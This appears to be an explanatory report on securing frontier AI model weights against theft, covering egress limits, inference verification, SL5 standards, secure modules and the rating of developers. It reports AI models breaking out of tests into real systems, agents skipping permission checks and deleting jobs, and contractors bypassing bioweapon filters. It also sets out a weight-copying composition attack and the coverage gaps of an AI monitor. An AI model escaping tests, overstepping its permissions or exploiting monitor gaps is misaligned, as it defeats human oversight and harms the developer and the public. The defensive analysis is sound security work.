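The limit has to apply to all routes together. If 10,000 servers are each allowed to send ten megabits per second, an attacker who controls all of them can steal the full two terabytes in under three minutes.

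### Letting normal answers through

The developer can't set the limit below what its customers need. Brown and colleagues estimate how much data an average user might receive in a day, starting with ten pages of text. For a service with a million such users, their figures give the following averages.

| What each user receives in a day | Average outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes at that rate |
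|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 2.8 megabits per second | 67 days |
| The text and one image | 142 megabits per second | 31 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 2.8 gigabits per second | 95 minutes |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 107 gigabits per second | 2.5 minutes |

A fairly strict limit is therefore workable for a text service but not for a video service. The developer also has to leave room for busy hours, so the limit will be several times the average traffic. If the limit is too low, customers will wait for their answers and managers will press the security team to raise it. A limit that traffic never comes near is probably too high.

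One solution is to put the language model on separate servers from the programs that create images, speech and video. Brown and colleagues point out that the developer can then limit the language model's servers to the small amount of data that text requires. The other programs, which produce the large files, don't need the language model's weights.

An attacker who took up the whole connection would block customers' answers, so the developer would soon hear about it. A more careful attacker could hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers sent to accounts they control. Brown and colleagues assume that about a tenth of the data in an answer could carry hidden information, and that an attacker could run up to 200,000 accounts on a service with 100 million daily users. If those accounts received only text, stealing two terabytes would take about nine years, or nearly seven months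 after 16-fold compression.

The developer can also restrict where data may go. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for controlling AI agents during training and tests. The agencies recommend that developers let agents connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A list of approved addresses is a poor substitute for an egress limit because an approved site may let anyone upload files. But the list does make a transfer to an unfamiliar address much easier to spot.

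### Checking the answers themselves

Simple filters can catch an attacker who sends the weights as long strings of numbers, but they are much less useful if he hides the data in ordinary-looking sentences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough method.

A language model picks each token partly at random, using numbers that a computer can reproduce from a starting value called a seed. The server records the seed, and a separate, trusted machine then runs the model on the same input with the same seed to check whether it picks the same tokens. Even if nobody has tampered with the server, small differences in hardware and software mean that the tokens won't always match exactly. The check has to allow for these differences, and an attacker can hide data only within that allowance.

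In tests on a 30-billion-weight model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of outgoing data that an attacker could use to less than 0.5%, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the attacker compressed the weights 16-fold, it would take only about 12 days, so the developer would still need the other controls.

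The checking takes less computing time than one might expect, because a model can usually process existing text three to ten times as fast as it writes new text. But the trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer must also protect. The largest model tested was also much smaller than a frontier model.

Rinberg and colleagues give two different false alarm rates, less than 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. A security team could investigate 100 but would probably start ignoring 10,000. Rinberg and colleagues intend the method mainly for moving from SL3 to SL4, so a developer can add it later.

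### Monitoring and testing

Monitoring has to catch a theft before it finishes. With a limit of ten megabits per second and 16-fold compression, a theft that began at six on a Friday evening would end at ten on Saturday night. A security team that read its alerts on Monday morning would be too late. The team needs somebody on duty all weekend with the authority to cut the connection.

A monitoring system can fail without anyone noticing, because people may take the absence of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. The October practices advise developers to test their monitoring by attacking it, and to plan a shutdown in case it stops working or someone tampers with it. They also suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its permitted area. RAND's experts have doubts about honeypots, so a developer shouldn't rely on canaries alone.

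A hidden mark in each copy can help after a theft. Brown and colleagues added marks that record where and when the developer made a copy, so if a marked copy turned up online, the developer would know which store to investigate. The marks took about a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but the team didn't test them against someone trying to remove them.

For the final test, the developer can give outside testers a researcher's account and ask them to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. It should measure how long the theft takes and how soon the security team notices and stops it. If the testers need 10 hours and the team needs 14, the defence has failed, even though the team detected the theft. The test doesn't work if the developer bars testers from the routes it is worried about, such as going through suppliers or administrators. If the same weakness appears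 in two reports in a row, nobody is fixing what the testers find.

AI systems can do some of the testing, but the October practices advise using them only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. The Hugging Face breach is a good reason to follow this advice.

### What developers say they have in place

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said that it required two people to authorise access to the weights and had begun limiting the bandwidth out of the systems that hold them. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

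*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's risk report, that by August 2026 the company still considered its protections insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the advanced methods of state-backed hackers. SL3 has to stop insiders, though not state operations. Anthropic also said that no leading developer had reached the required level of security.

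OpenAI has given less detail. According to ProtoThema, it responded to the December ratings by saying that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. A reviewer can't match that description to any particular control. They would need to know at least how many people can copy the weights, what the egress limit is, and the result of the last attempt to steal a dummy file.

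## Preparing for levels 4 and 5

SL4 and SL5 need buildings, chips, suppliers and vetted staff that nobody can obtain quickly. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that a company can reach SL4 in two to three years with its own money, but that SL5 takes five years or more and requires active government support. A developer that started in December 2026 would therefore reach SL4 between December 2028 and December 2029, and SL5 no earlier than December 2031.

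That is at least two years later than the SL5 Task Force's target. The five-year estimate isn't broken down by item, so a reviewer can't tell which item takes the longest. Sella Nevo, one of the agenda's two senior authors, had earlier proposed a government-led sprint of two to three years, which suggests the disagreement is partly about how much help developers will get.

### Why a developer can't add these levels late

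A shielded room must be completely enclosed, and every cable, air duct and water pipe that enters it needs special treatment. To shield a working data centre, the developer would have to move servers out and reroute power and cooling. The developer also can't add a security feature to a chip after it is made. Nobody recorded the history of parts it bought before it had rules for suppliers. Vetting comes too late for an employee who has already had access for three years.

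Waiting for an emergency could also slow deliveries. Western AI data centres depend on some components made in China, according to IAPS. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, China could quietly delay shipments of generators and transformers if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence, which is also when an American developer would most want to upgrade its security.

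Developers may be able to add some defences later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) concerns sites that inspectors might monitor under an AI treaty. The inspectors would intercept network traffic, so they would need to block other ways of getting data out. Similar defences might help a developer that hadn't shielded a building in time, but they wouldn't give it better chips.

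Developers also have few established rules to follow. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that the most widely used security standards weren't designed for AI training, and NIST published only a first draft of its analysis of AI data centres in July 2026.

### The draft SL5 standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Task Force's draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers model weights, research software, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that a rival could use for distillation. It addresses the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all of these, whereas RAND's levels measure only confidentiality. It treats an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself to outside systems as a kind of insider, but has no measures designed specifically for that threat.

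The draft adapts just over 40 of NIST's controls, from ten families such as access control and personnel security. Nearly half concern communications or the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues left most ordinary controls for later versions, so a developer that implemented the whole draft would still not meet SL5.

The architecture has an isolated network with more tightly protected areas inside it, called Weight Enclaves.

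| Area | What happens there | Code allowed | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Enclave | Training, running and studying the protected models | Only tested and signed code | A link of limited capacity to the SL5 Network; none directly to other enclaves |
| Rest of the SL5 Network | Research, experiments and lower-risk models | Some unreviewed code, in confined environments | Encrypted links between approved sites; none to outside networks |
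| Black Zone | Work that doesn't need protected information | No special limits | No network path to protected information |

The limit on the enclave's outgoing link matters most if every other defence fails. If 10,000 AI research agents in an enclave each send out 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the link must carry two megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could send out a two-terabyte model in under 12 days, or in about 17 hours after 16-fold compression. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If the reasoning makes up 90% of the tokens, the developer can cut the limit to a tenth, and stealing the compressed model would then take about a week. The thief would still have to get the model off the isolated network. The draft leaves the limit for developers to set.

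Training data still has to come in from outside. It first goes to a physically separate staging area, where software scans it for poisoned examples and hidden instructions, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method reliably detects such content from a sophisticated attacker. An air gap therefore does little to prevent poisoning, though it makes it harder for a poisoned model to send anything out.

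The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which US agencies follow when they build rooms for highly classified material. All equipment on the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone, a soundproofed enclosure with motion detectors and continuous walls, floor and ceiling. Windows are banned unless a safety code requires them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are also banned, which rules out mobile phones and video calls.

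The biggest change from government practice is that the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions, because a company that inspects itself may be lenient when failing the inspection would delay its research.

### One control from each area

Control PE-19(1) deals with the radio signals and changes in power use that side-channel attacks exploit. The draft requires radio shielding around the Red Zone and equipment that smooths the zone's power supply. Racks that process protected models need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. A reviewer could ask testers to put a transmitter inside a closed rack and measure how much of the signal gets out. Whether the racks need that much shielding is unsettled.

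SC-49, the hardware example, requires hardware to separate one part of a system from another. In an AI server, a general-purpose processor called the host runs the operating system and sends work to the AI chips. Under the draft, each AI chip must be able to block the host from reading the chip's protected memory, even if an attacker fully controls the host.

PS-3 requires companies to screen staff before giving them access and again at intervals. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and at the top two levels investigators also interview the employee and their references. Companies can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use.

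This control could affect far more people than the few who look after the weights. Only staff at the highest sensitivity level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and every terminal on the SL5 Network is in one. A developer with 200 researchers on the network would have to clear them all to that level or continuously escort those it hadn't cleared. If one escort could watch five people, 200 uncleared researchers would need 40 escorts. Thiergart and colleagues may not intend this, but a developer should settle whether the rule applies to all these researchers before it designs the offices.

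For the supply chain, SR-5(2) requires the developer to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Testers check that the host can't read protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity, and that it rejects unsigned code. If an attacker has visibly altered 100 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a developer who tests 300 has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the altered chips. If the attacker has altered only ten, the chance falls to 26%. A chip with a hidden backdoor might also pass the test, so the draft calls for physical inspection and for precautions at the factory as well.

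### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Thiergart and colleagues find three main gaps in current AI chips' confidential computing. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code, so they aren't secure on their own. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security promises. No current product prevents composition attacks, in which an intruder combines permitted operations to do something forbidden.

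A simple composition attack could use matrix multiplication, which a language model performs constantly. The chip multiplies a table of weights by a table of inputs. If an intruder controls the host and supplies an identity matrix as the input, the multiplication leaves the weights unchanged and the result is an exact copy of them. The intruder then uses another permitted operation to return the result. Checking signatures doesn't prevent this because every piece of code involved has a valid one.

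One solution is for the chip to accept operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Another is to fuse several operations into one verified program so that the host can't rearrange them. But researchers would need a new program whenever they changed how the model calculates. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either approach will work for training and for research on a model's inner workings.

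*CloakLM* (2026) aims to protect the weights while they are in a chip's memory. Common AI software stores them in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which makes a copied block easy to use. An attacker could copy them through another customer's program on the same server, a neighbouring chip, or a probe on the connection between the chip and the host. *CloakLM* breaks the weights into pieces and rearranges them, so they are hard to reassemble from a raw copy of the memory. This should slow an attacker who has only the raw copy. It is much weaker against one who also learns how the software finds the pieces, so it can't replace encryption or tamper protection at SL5.

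### Training across several sites

Developers may want to spread a training run over several sites because no single site has enough electrical power. Each site then computes corrections to the model's weights and shares them with the others. The simplest method produces one correction for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. An attacker could therefore use any connection fast enough for these exchanges to steal the weights.

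Exchanging corrections for a two-terabyte model every ten seconds takes 1.6 terabits per second. If the enclave's link were limited to ten megabits per second, a single exchange would take more than 18 days. Under the draft, enclaves have to send anything over the limit on encrypted disks. A courier who carried two terabytes once a day would average about 185 megabits per second, but the sites would exchange corrections once a day instead of 8,640 times. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative option for some training, and accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

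They might relax the rule if developers could trust long-distance connections. The draft already allows ordinary research traffic between sites if it passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Each device has to meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. *AI Security Priorities* points out that this standard wasn't written with state attackers explicitly in mind. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

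If nobody can secure the links between sites, the developer has to find one site with enough power for the whole training run. That site would be easier to guard than five, but an attacker could stop the training by damaging a single power supply. A developer that has already spread its chips across several states may have no single site large enough.

### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, roughly an AI chip sealed inside a tamper-resistant box. The proposal develops RAND's 2024 idea of a device that can't release the weights it holds. Unlike an ordinary server, the module would have no operating system or drivers for an attacker to take over. It would accept requests through a narrow interface and perform only the operations needed to answer them.

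The developer would write the weights once into a separate part of the memory. Fixed circuits would carry them to the calculating part but never to the area that holds inputs and answers. An independent monitor would watch for forbidden operations, and the module could erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. Because the module would be much simpler than a general-purpose chip, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it follow the security rules.

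Several parts of the module don't exist yet. Tamper-resistance firms estimate that protection against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. By that estimate, if work had begun when the agenda appeared in July 2026, the protection would be ready between January 2028 and July 2030, and it would still have to be built into a complete module. According to the agenda, the full device is several years from production.

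Even a box that no one could break into could leak some of the weights through its answers, since an attacker who asks enough questions may be able to work them out. To reduce this risk, the designers could return less detail with each answer, add small random errors, or look for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades learning how to make devices that use secret keys without revealing them, but no comparable body of research exists for AI models.

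The module would also suit only some of a developer's work, so developers can't count on it to protect a model throughout its life. A company could use it to run a finished model, but training changes the weights constantly, and researchers who study a model's inner workings need to see more than its answers. A chip built for one kind of model might also be useless for the next.

### A secure data centre for finished models

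On 4 August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a purpose-built site for running trained models at SL5, and concluded that one "can be built today with proven technologies". This seems to conflict with RAND's statement two years earlier that SL5 wasn't possible.

The 2026 design relies on strict partitioning, data diodes and formal verification. Partitioning divides the site into separate areas, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the rest. A data diode is a network device whose hardware can send data in only one direction. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that a firewall can't guarantee one-way flow, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in its software can change its rules.

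If no information can leave an area, its secrets are safe even when an attacker controls every computer in it. But a site that runs a model has to send out answers. A diode on the outgoing line would stop anyone from using that line to break in, but wouldn't stop a compromised machine from hiding pieces of the weights in the answers. The site would still need to limit or check what it sends out.

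Formal verification means proving mathematically that every case a design allows follows a stated rule, including cases that nobody has tested. RAND proposes it for the protocols that pass data between areas. The proof wouldn't rule out a component altered at the factory, or an attack that the rule didn't cover.

RAND accepts that the site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (March 2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young describe similar choices for an AI data centre that could withstand attacks by a state. Their design tolerates delays and interruptions, uses custom equipment, has no networking, limits what people can bring in, and keeps very few staff on site.

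Comer and Young think adding security controls to a general-purpose system has limited potential. They prefer to start with the task and remove every feature it doesn't need. The SL5 Task Force is trying to secure a working research environment, where people and models constantly write new code, so it can't remove nearly as many features.

The claims about readiness therefore refer to different tasks:

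| Source | Task | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | SL5 for training, research, internal use and public services | Not possible at the time |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | SL5 for developing models and using them internally | Available as an option by 2028 or 2029 |
| *AI Security Priorities*, July 2026 | SL5 for an AI company | At least five years, with government help |
| *AI Security Priorities*, July 2026 | Running finished models in secure weight modules | Several years from production |
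| RAND, August 2026 | Running finished models at an isolated, special-purpose site | Can be built today |

RAND's two statements are compatible, because an isolated site with fixed software is much easier to secure than a whole company. But the claim that such a site can be built rests on an engineering argument. RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes, and nobody has yet attacked a finished site.

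The site also protects a model only after it arrives. If the developer trained the model at SL3, a state could steal it before the move, and copies could remain in the research systems afterwards. A defence ministry that wants to run an existing model on secret data could reasonably ask for such a site now. A developer mainly worried about the theft of an automated AI researcher would still have to secure the systems used to train it.

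### What high security costs

Neither the draft standard nor the agenda's estimates for SL4 and SL5 include a cost. The nearest public figure is Nevo's, which is tens of billions of dollars for full-scale government sites. IAPS reports that large companies plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres. If the industry spent $300 billion a year, a $20 billion facility built over three years would take up about 2% of its spending, but it could still be far too expensive for one developer.

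Lost sales might cost a developer more than the $20 billion facility. The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible systems, so a model that exists only there can't serve ordinary customers. If the model would have earned $1 billion a month, keeping it inside for 20 months would cost as much as the facility. The Task Force assumes that the model will by then be worth more for internal research than for sale, but that may not be true for a developer that needs the revenue to pay for its chips.

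The chips themselves may not run much slower. NVIDIA measured minimal overhead when its Blackwell Ultra chips ran models with confidential computing switched on, but it was testing its own product, and that protection falls short of SL5. For secure weight modules, *AI Security Priorities* suggests aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%.

Researchers would lose more time waiting. They can't write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because every program first needs testing and a signature. If each approval takes four hours, trying 20 small changes that each depend on the previous result would take 80 hours, or ten working days, when it might otherwise have taken an afternoon. The draft reduces this problem by letting staff test unreviewed code elsewhere on the SL5 Network, but that doesn't help with experiments that need the weights.

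The rules also affect employees' lives outside work. From the third sensitivity level, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. *AI Security Priorities* warns that overly strict rules could slow research, put off talented applicants and leave the company dependent on a few cleared people. To keep two cleared people on site around the clock, a developer needs at least nine working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness.

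### What only governments can supply

The main economic argument for public money is that much of the benefit of this security goes to people outside the company. *AI Security Priorities* suggests subsidies, tax incentives, government contracts tied to security levels, and rules that apply to every developer, so that careful developers don't fall behind. Governments can also supply things that a company can't buy.

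| Government help | Why a company can't replace it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Agencies learn about foreign operations in secret | Few of the developer's staff may read it |
| Deeper background checks | Investigators have more legal authority and access to official records | Clearances are slow and difficult for foreign staff |
| Testing by state-level attackers | Agencies have methods that commercial testers lack | The agency learns the developer's weaknesses |
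| NSA-certified encryption devices and trusted chip factories | They are reserved for the government and its contractors | The developer may have to take government contracts |
| Secure sites and counterintelligence | Private companies lack the legal powers | The developer gives up some control |

Governments can check applicants' backgrounds more thoroughly than companies can. A company can look up an applicant's criminal record and previous jobs. Government investigators also examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, and sometimes use a polygraph test. Lying to them can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. *AI Security Priorities* describes North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get past ordinary checks and into remote IT jobs at American companies.

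Instead of requiring a full clearance, the government could check only whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service and leave the rest of the vetting to the company. That would avoid some of the delay, but Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. They also doubt that a developer could monitor its staff closely enough under the privacy laws of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

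The same shortage of people with security clearances can hold up intelligence sharing. A warning about a planted employee is little use if nobody at the company is allowed to read it. An agency may also withhold details that would reveal its source. Developers can start with unclassified descriptions of how foreign agencies recruit and break in. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and set up better channels for sharing such information.

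Government involvement doesn't guarantee good security. Foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, as IAPS acknowledges. Public projects also depend on budgets and elections. The partnerships that *AI Security Priorities* uses as templates often have contracts lasting more than 20 years, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. If a developer relied on government clearances or buildings, a political dispute could disrupt its access to its own model.

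The government could also become a threat to the developer. If it vets the staff, owns the building and tests the defences, it has several ways to reach the weights or pressure the people who guard them. The draft's two-person rule could help if the developer kept one of the two approvals and stored part of the encryption key elsewhere. But a government can change the law or seize a site, so legal limits and independent oversight matter as well as technical controls.

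Some of the people calling for government help could profit from it. Several contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and they disclose that the recommendations could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers check the work for such bias. The case for government help with intelligence and vetting doesn't depend on Irregular's opinion, since the companies plainly lack those powers. Large subsidies are easier to dispute, and a government should ask for a design with cost estimates before it agrees to pay.

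## Checking whether a developer meets a level

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had been rated at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed sources. Reuters couldn't verify the ratings, according to Daily Sabah. Press coverage doesn't identify the assessors or give the date or method of their work, so readers can't tell whether the assessors attacked the defences or only read about them.

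The rating also covers two different results. A company at SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, while a company just below it can't yet claim that. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta takes the rating to suggest that both companies can deter cybercriminals, which follows only if they are at SL3. Gupta also writes "at or below", which would include a company at SL1, and the summary above Free Press Journal's article uses "below", which rules out SL3. Anyone quoting the rating should keep to "at or just below".

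Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Her view fits the rating, but she may have seen the same assessments as the unnamed sources, so it's unclear how independent her view is.

Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights. According to ynet, a spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers. OpenAI gave only the general answer mentioned earlier, about layers of protection. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies the press quoted.

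*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release, not its training. If the model is already trained, Anthropic has to protect the weights from theft for six more weeks, when they are most valuable. Had it delayed the start of training instead, there would be no weights to steal yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend the delay if "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A reviewer would want to know which test results would satisfy him.

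### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published on 14 August 2026, gives the most detailed public account of any of these defences. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading of it by the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, describes the appendix on weight security. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, corporate spies and hacktivists, who break into systems for a political cause. As mentioned earlier, they are still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days in one attack.

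ASL-3 and SL3 are easy to confuse, but only SL3 requires a developer to defend against all insiders. A developer could meet every requirement of ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 because it isn't protected against some of its own staff. The assessors could therefore have placed Anthropic just below SL3 without contradicting Anthropic's report.

Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others. Models are improving faster than defences. Whenever the company makes it harder to distil a model or open an account under a false name, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

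Any rating therefore needs a date. The August report covers events up to 15 July, so its information was a month old on publication and nearly five months old when the December ratings appeared. The report also came out 11 days before RAND's list of 262 controls for SL3, so it can't show how many of those controls Anthropic has in place.

The appendix lists ten controls:

| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
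| Restrict who can log in, and from where | Hardware security keys; approved devices only; hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts; no privileged operations from unapproved network locations |
| Restrict which programs can run | Binary allowlisting, which blocks every program that isn't on an approved list |
| Restrict where the weights can go | Egress limits; approved cloud storage locations; a network divided into segments |
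| Prevent one person from acting alone | Two-party approval for access to the weights |
| Notice an attack | Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity |

None of the ten controls covers locks and guards, hardware altered before delivery, or staff vetting. Anthropic may well have such measures, but the list is not evidence of them. The company also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six. Egress limits and two-party approval are probably the most useful controls against an insider. If the six were chosen at random, there would be only a 13% chance that neither of these two had a redacted caveat.

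A developer can reasonably redact details that would help an attacker, but somebody outside the company should then read the full version. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but hadn't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an outside review of the February report, but it covers the argument about automated research, not the security of the weights.

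A developer can also have a few advanced controls and still be below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that binary allowlisting is part of RAND's SL4 benchmark. SL4 requires egress limits in hardware, but Anthropic's ran on the network in February 2026.

The report also revealed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic doesn't plan to release and considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be extremely bad and objects that it has only ASL-3 protection. A reviewer who examined only released models would have missed Model 2.

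### What other developers disclose

Under OpenAI's framework, a model may need extra security during development, whether or not anyone outside the company will use it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this an exception among such policies. The rule covers only models that have reached the Critical threshold or that OpenAI expects to reach it, and OpenAI describes the required measures only vaguely. The essay also cites some signs that OpenAI has adopted controls from the SL4 list, though OpenAI gives less public detail than Anthropic.

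Google names RAND levels as targets for its thresholds, but that doesn't show it has reached them. The December ratings don't cover Google, Meta or xAI. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everybody is responsible for safety. The remark is second-hand and isn't about theft, but a reviewer would struggle to assess any company where nobody in particular was responsible for a control.

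Anthropic says that no leading developer can stop sophisticated insiders and states. This is also only an opinion about its competitors, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems.

An investor who compared companies by counting their known lapses would reward those that disclose least. Many of the known lapses of 2026 are Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic published them. It is fairer to ask every developer the same questions and treat a refusal to answer as missing evidence.

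### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| A list of controls | What the developer intends to do | Whether the controls work or cover every copy |
| An audit | Whether the controls worked in the cases the auditor examined | Whether they would stop a determined attacker together |
| An attempted theft by hired experts | That a route to the weights exists, if they succeed | That no route exists, if they fail |
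| The record of incidents | Which defences failed, and how long the failures lasted | Thefts that nobody noticed |

Audits are much better at finding careless habits than rare, deliberate abuse. Suppose staff approve 2,000 requests to use the weights in a year, and an auditor checks 60 of them at random and finds nothing wrong. The auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of the requests, or 100, were improper, and a thief needs just one to steal the weights. The auditor should therefore also check the most unusual cases, such as the largest transfers and approvals given at three in the morning.

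A successful theft by hired experts is the clearest evidence that a developer falls short of a level. If they get a dummy file out by a method that an OC3 attacker could use, the developer isn't at SL3, however many controls it has. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the developer meets the level. After one failure, the upper limit on the true success rate, at 95% confidence, is still 95%. After ten independent failures it is 26%, and it takes 59 in a row to bring it below 5%.

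Nobody will pay for 59 attempts, and the testers also have less time than the attackers they imitate. Five testers have 20 person-weeks over four weeks, while an OC3 operation with ten people and four months has about 170. The developer can make up some of the difference by giving the testers an employee's account, the source code and a map of the network, which might take a real attacker months to obtain.

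The reviewer should also ask which weaknesses the developer already knows about. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. But Mowshowitz reports that none was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. A reviewer who saw only the tester's findings could have overestimated the system's security.

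### Lapses in 2026

Some of the year's security lapses happened at the developers and others at their suppliers. None is known to have led to the theft of weights, but several show how defences fail.

| Lapse | What failed | Why it matters for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors got a key to Mythos Preview (April) | A data-collection platform that Anthropic's vendors used | A supplier's flaw led to a restricted model |
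| Contractors' requests bypassed the filters for biological weapons (May 2025 to April 2026) | A setting that turned off the filters and their log | The evidence of a failure can disappear along with the control |
| Unmonitored AI agents worked on a sensitive Anthropic cluster | Old instructions that made the agents skip permission checks | Anthropic found out only after an agent deleted other people's jobs |
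| Red-teamers got into Anthropic's Slack (October) | Products from other companies | Staff may share know-how and passwords in chat |

Anthropic reported the first three lapses itself, according to ai.rud.is, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also describes the second. The account of the Slack intrusion comes from Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Because the newsletter is commentary, a reviewer should ask for the testers' own report before relying on that account.

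The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but took far too long to notice. An intruder with two weeks' access to the weights themselves could have copied about 1.5 terabytes through a connection limited to ten megabits a second. The contractors' access may be the same episode as the Discord group's use of Mythos in April, because both involved contractors, although the accounts differ on how they got in.

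Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic also broke out of tests and into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, which the company found by going back through old test runs after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became public. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered, including which period and models the 141,006 runs in its review covered and whether the company can now confirm that there were no other incidents. A reviewer needs these answers to know how much of the company's activity the search covered.

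### Why "no theft detected" proves little

Anthropic noticed the unmonitored agents because one of them broke something. Copying weights doesn't damage anything, so a developer might not notice a theft. Having no known thefts is stronger evidence of good security the more likely the developer would have been to notice one.

Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 30% chance a developer's weights have already been stolen. If the developer would notice only 20% of thefts, a report that it has found none lowers the insurer's estimate to about 26%. If it would notice 90% of thefts, the same report lowers the estimate to about 4%. The insurer can't tell from the report which case applies, so it has to ask for the results of detection tests, such as how soon the security team noticed the last attempt to take a dummy file.

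A monitoring system can also sound more complete than it is. Anthropic uses AI models to check the work of its internal agents. One of these monitors covers 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If an agent needed 100 actions in that other traffic to prepare a theft, and only this monitor covered them, it would have about an 18% chance of sampling at least one.

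A second stage filters out false alarms, and staff examine about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz reports that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the genuine ones. If it discarded half of them, the 18% would fall to 9%, and further if the monitor failed to recognise some of the cases it sampled. The 9% illustrates the calculation a reviewer should do for each monitoring system. It isn't Anthropic's chance of catching a theft, because Anthropic may have other defences that monitor the weights directly.

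### A rating procedure

RAND's levels describe whole systems, so the reviewer has to find every part that could expose the weights. The work has four steps.

1. Fix the scope and the attacker. Name the models, including unreleased ones and late checkpoints, and the category of attacker. List everyone the definition leaves out.
2. List the copies of the weights. For each one, record its location, its owner, its size after compression, and every person or program that can read it. Check the developer's list with a separate search.
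3. Test each of RAND's nine categories of attack against each copy. Mark the result as a pass, a failure or untested.
4. Take the weakest result as the rating. An untested combination can't count as a pass.

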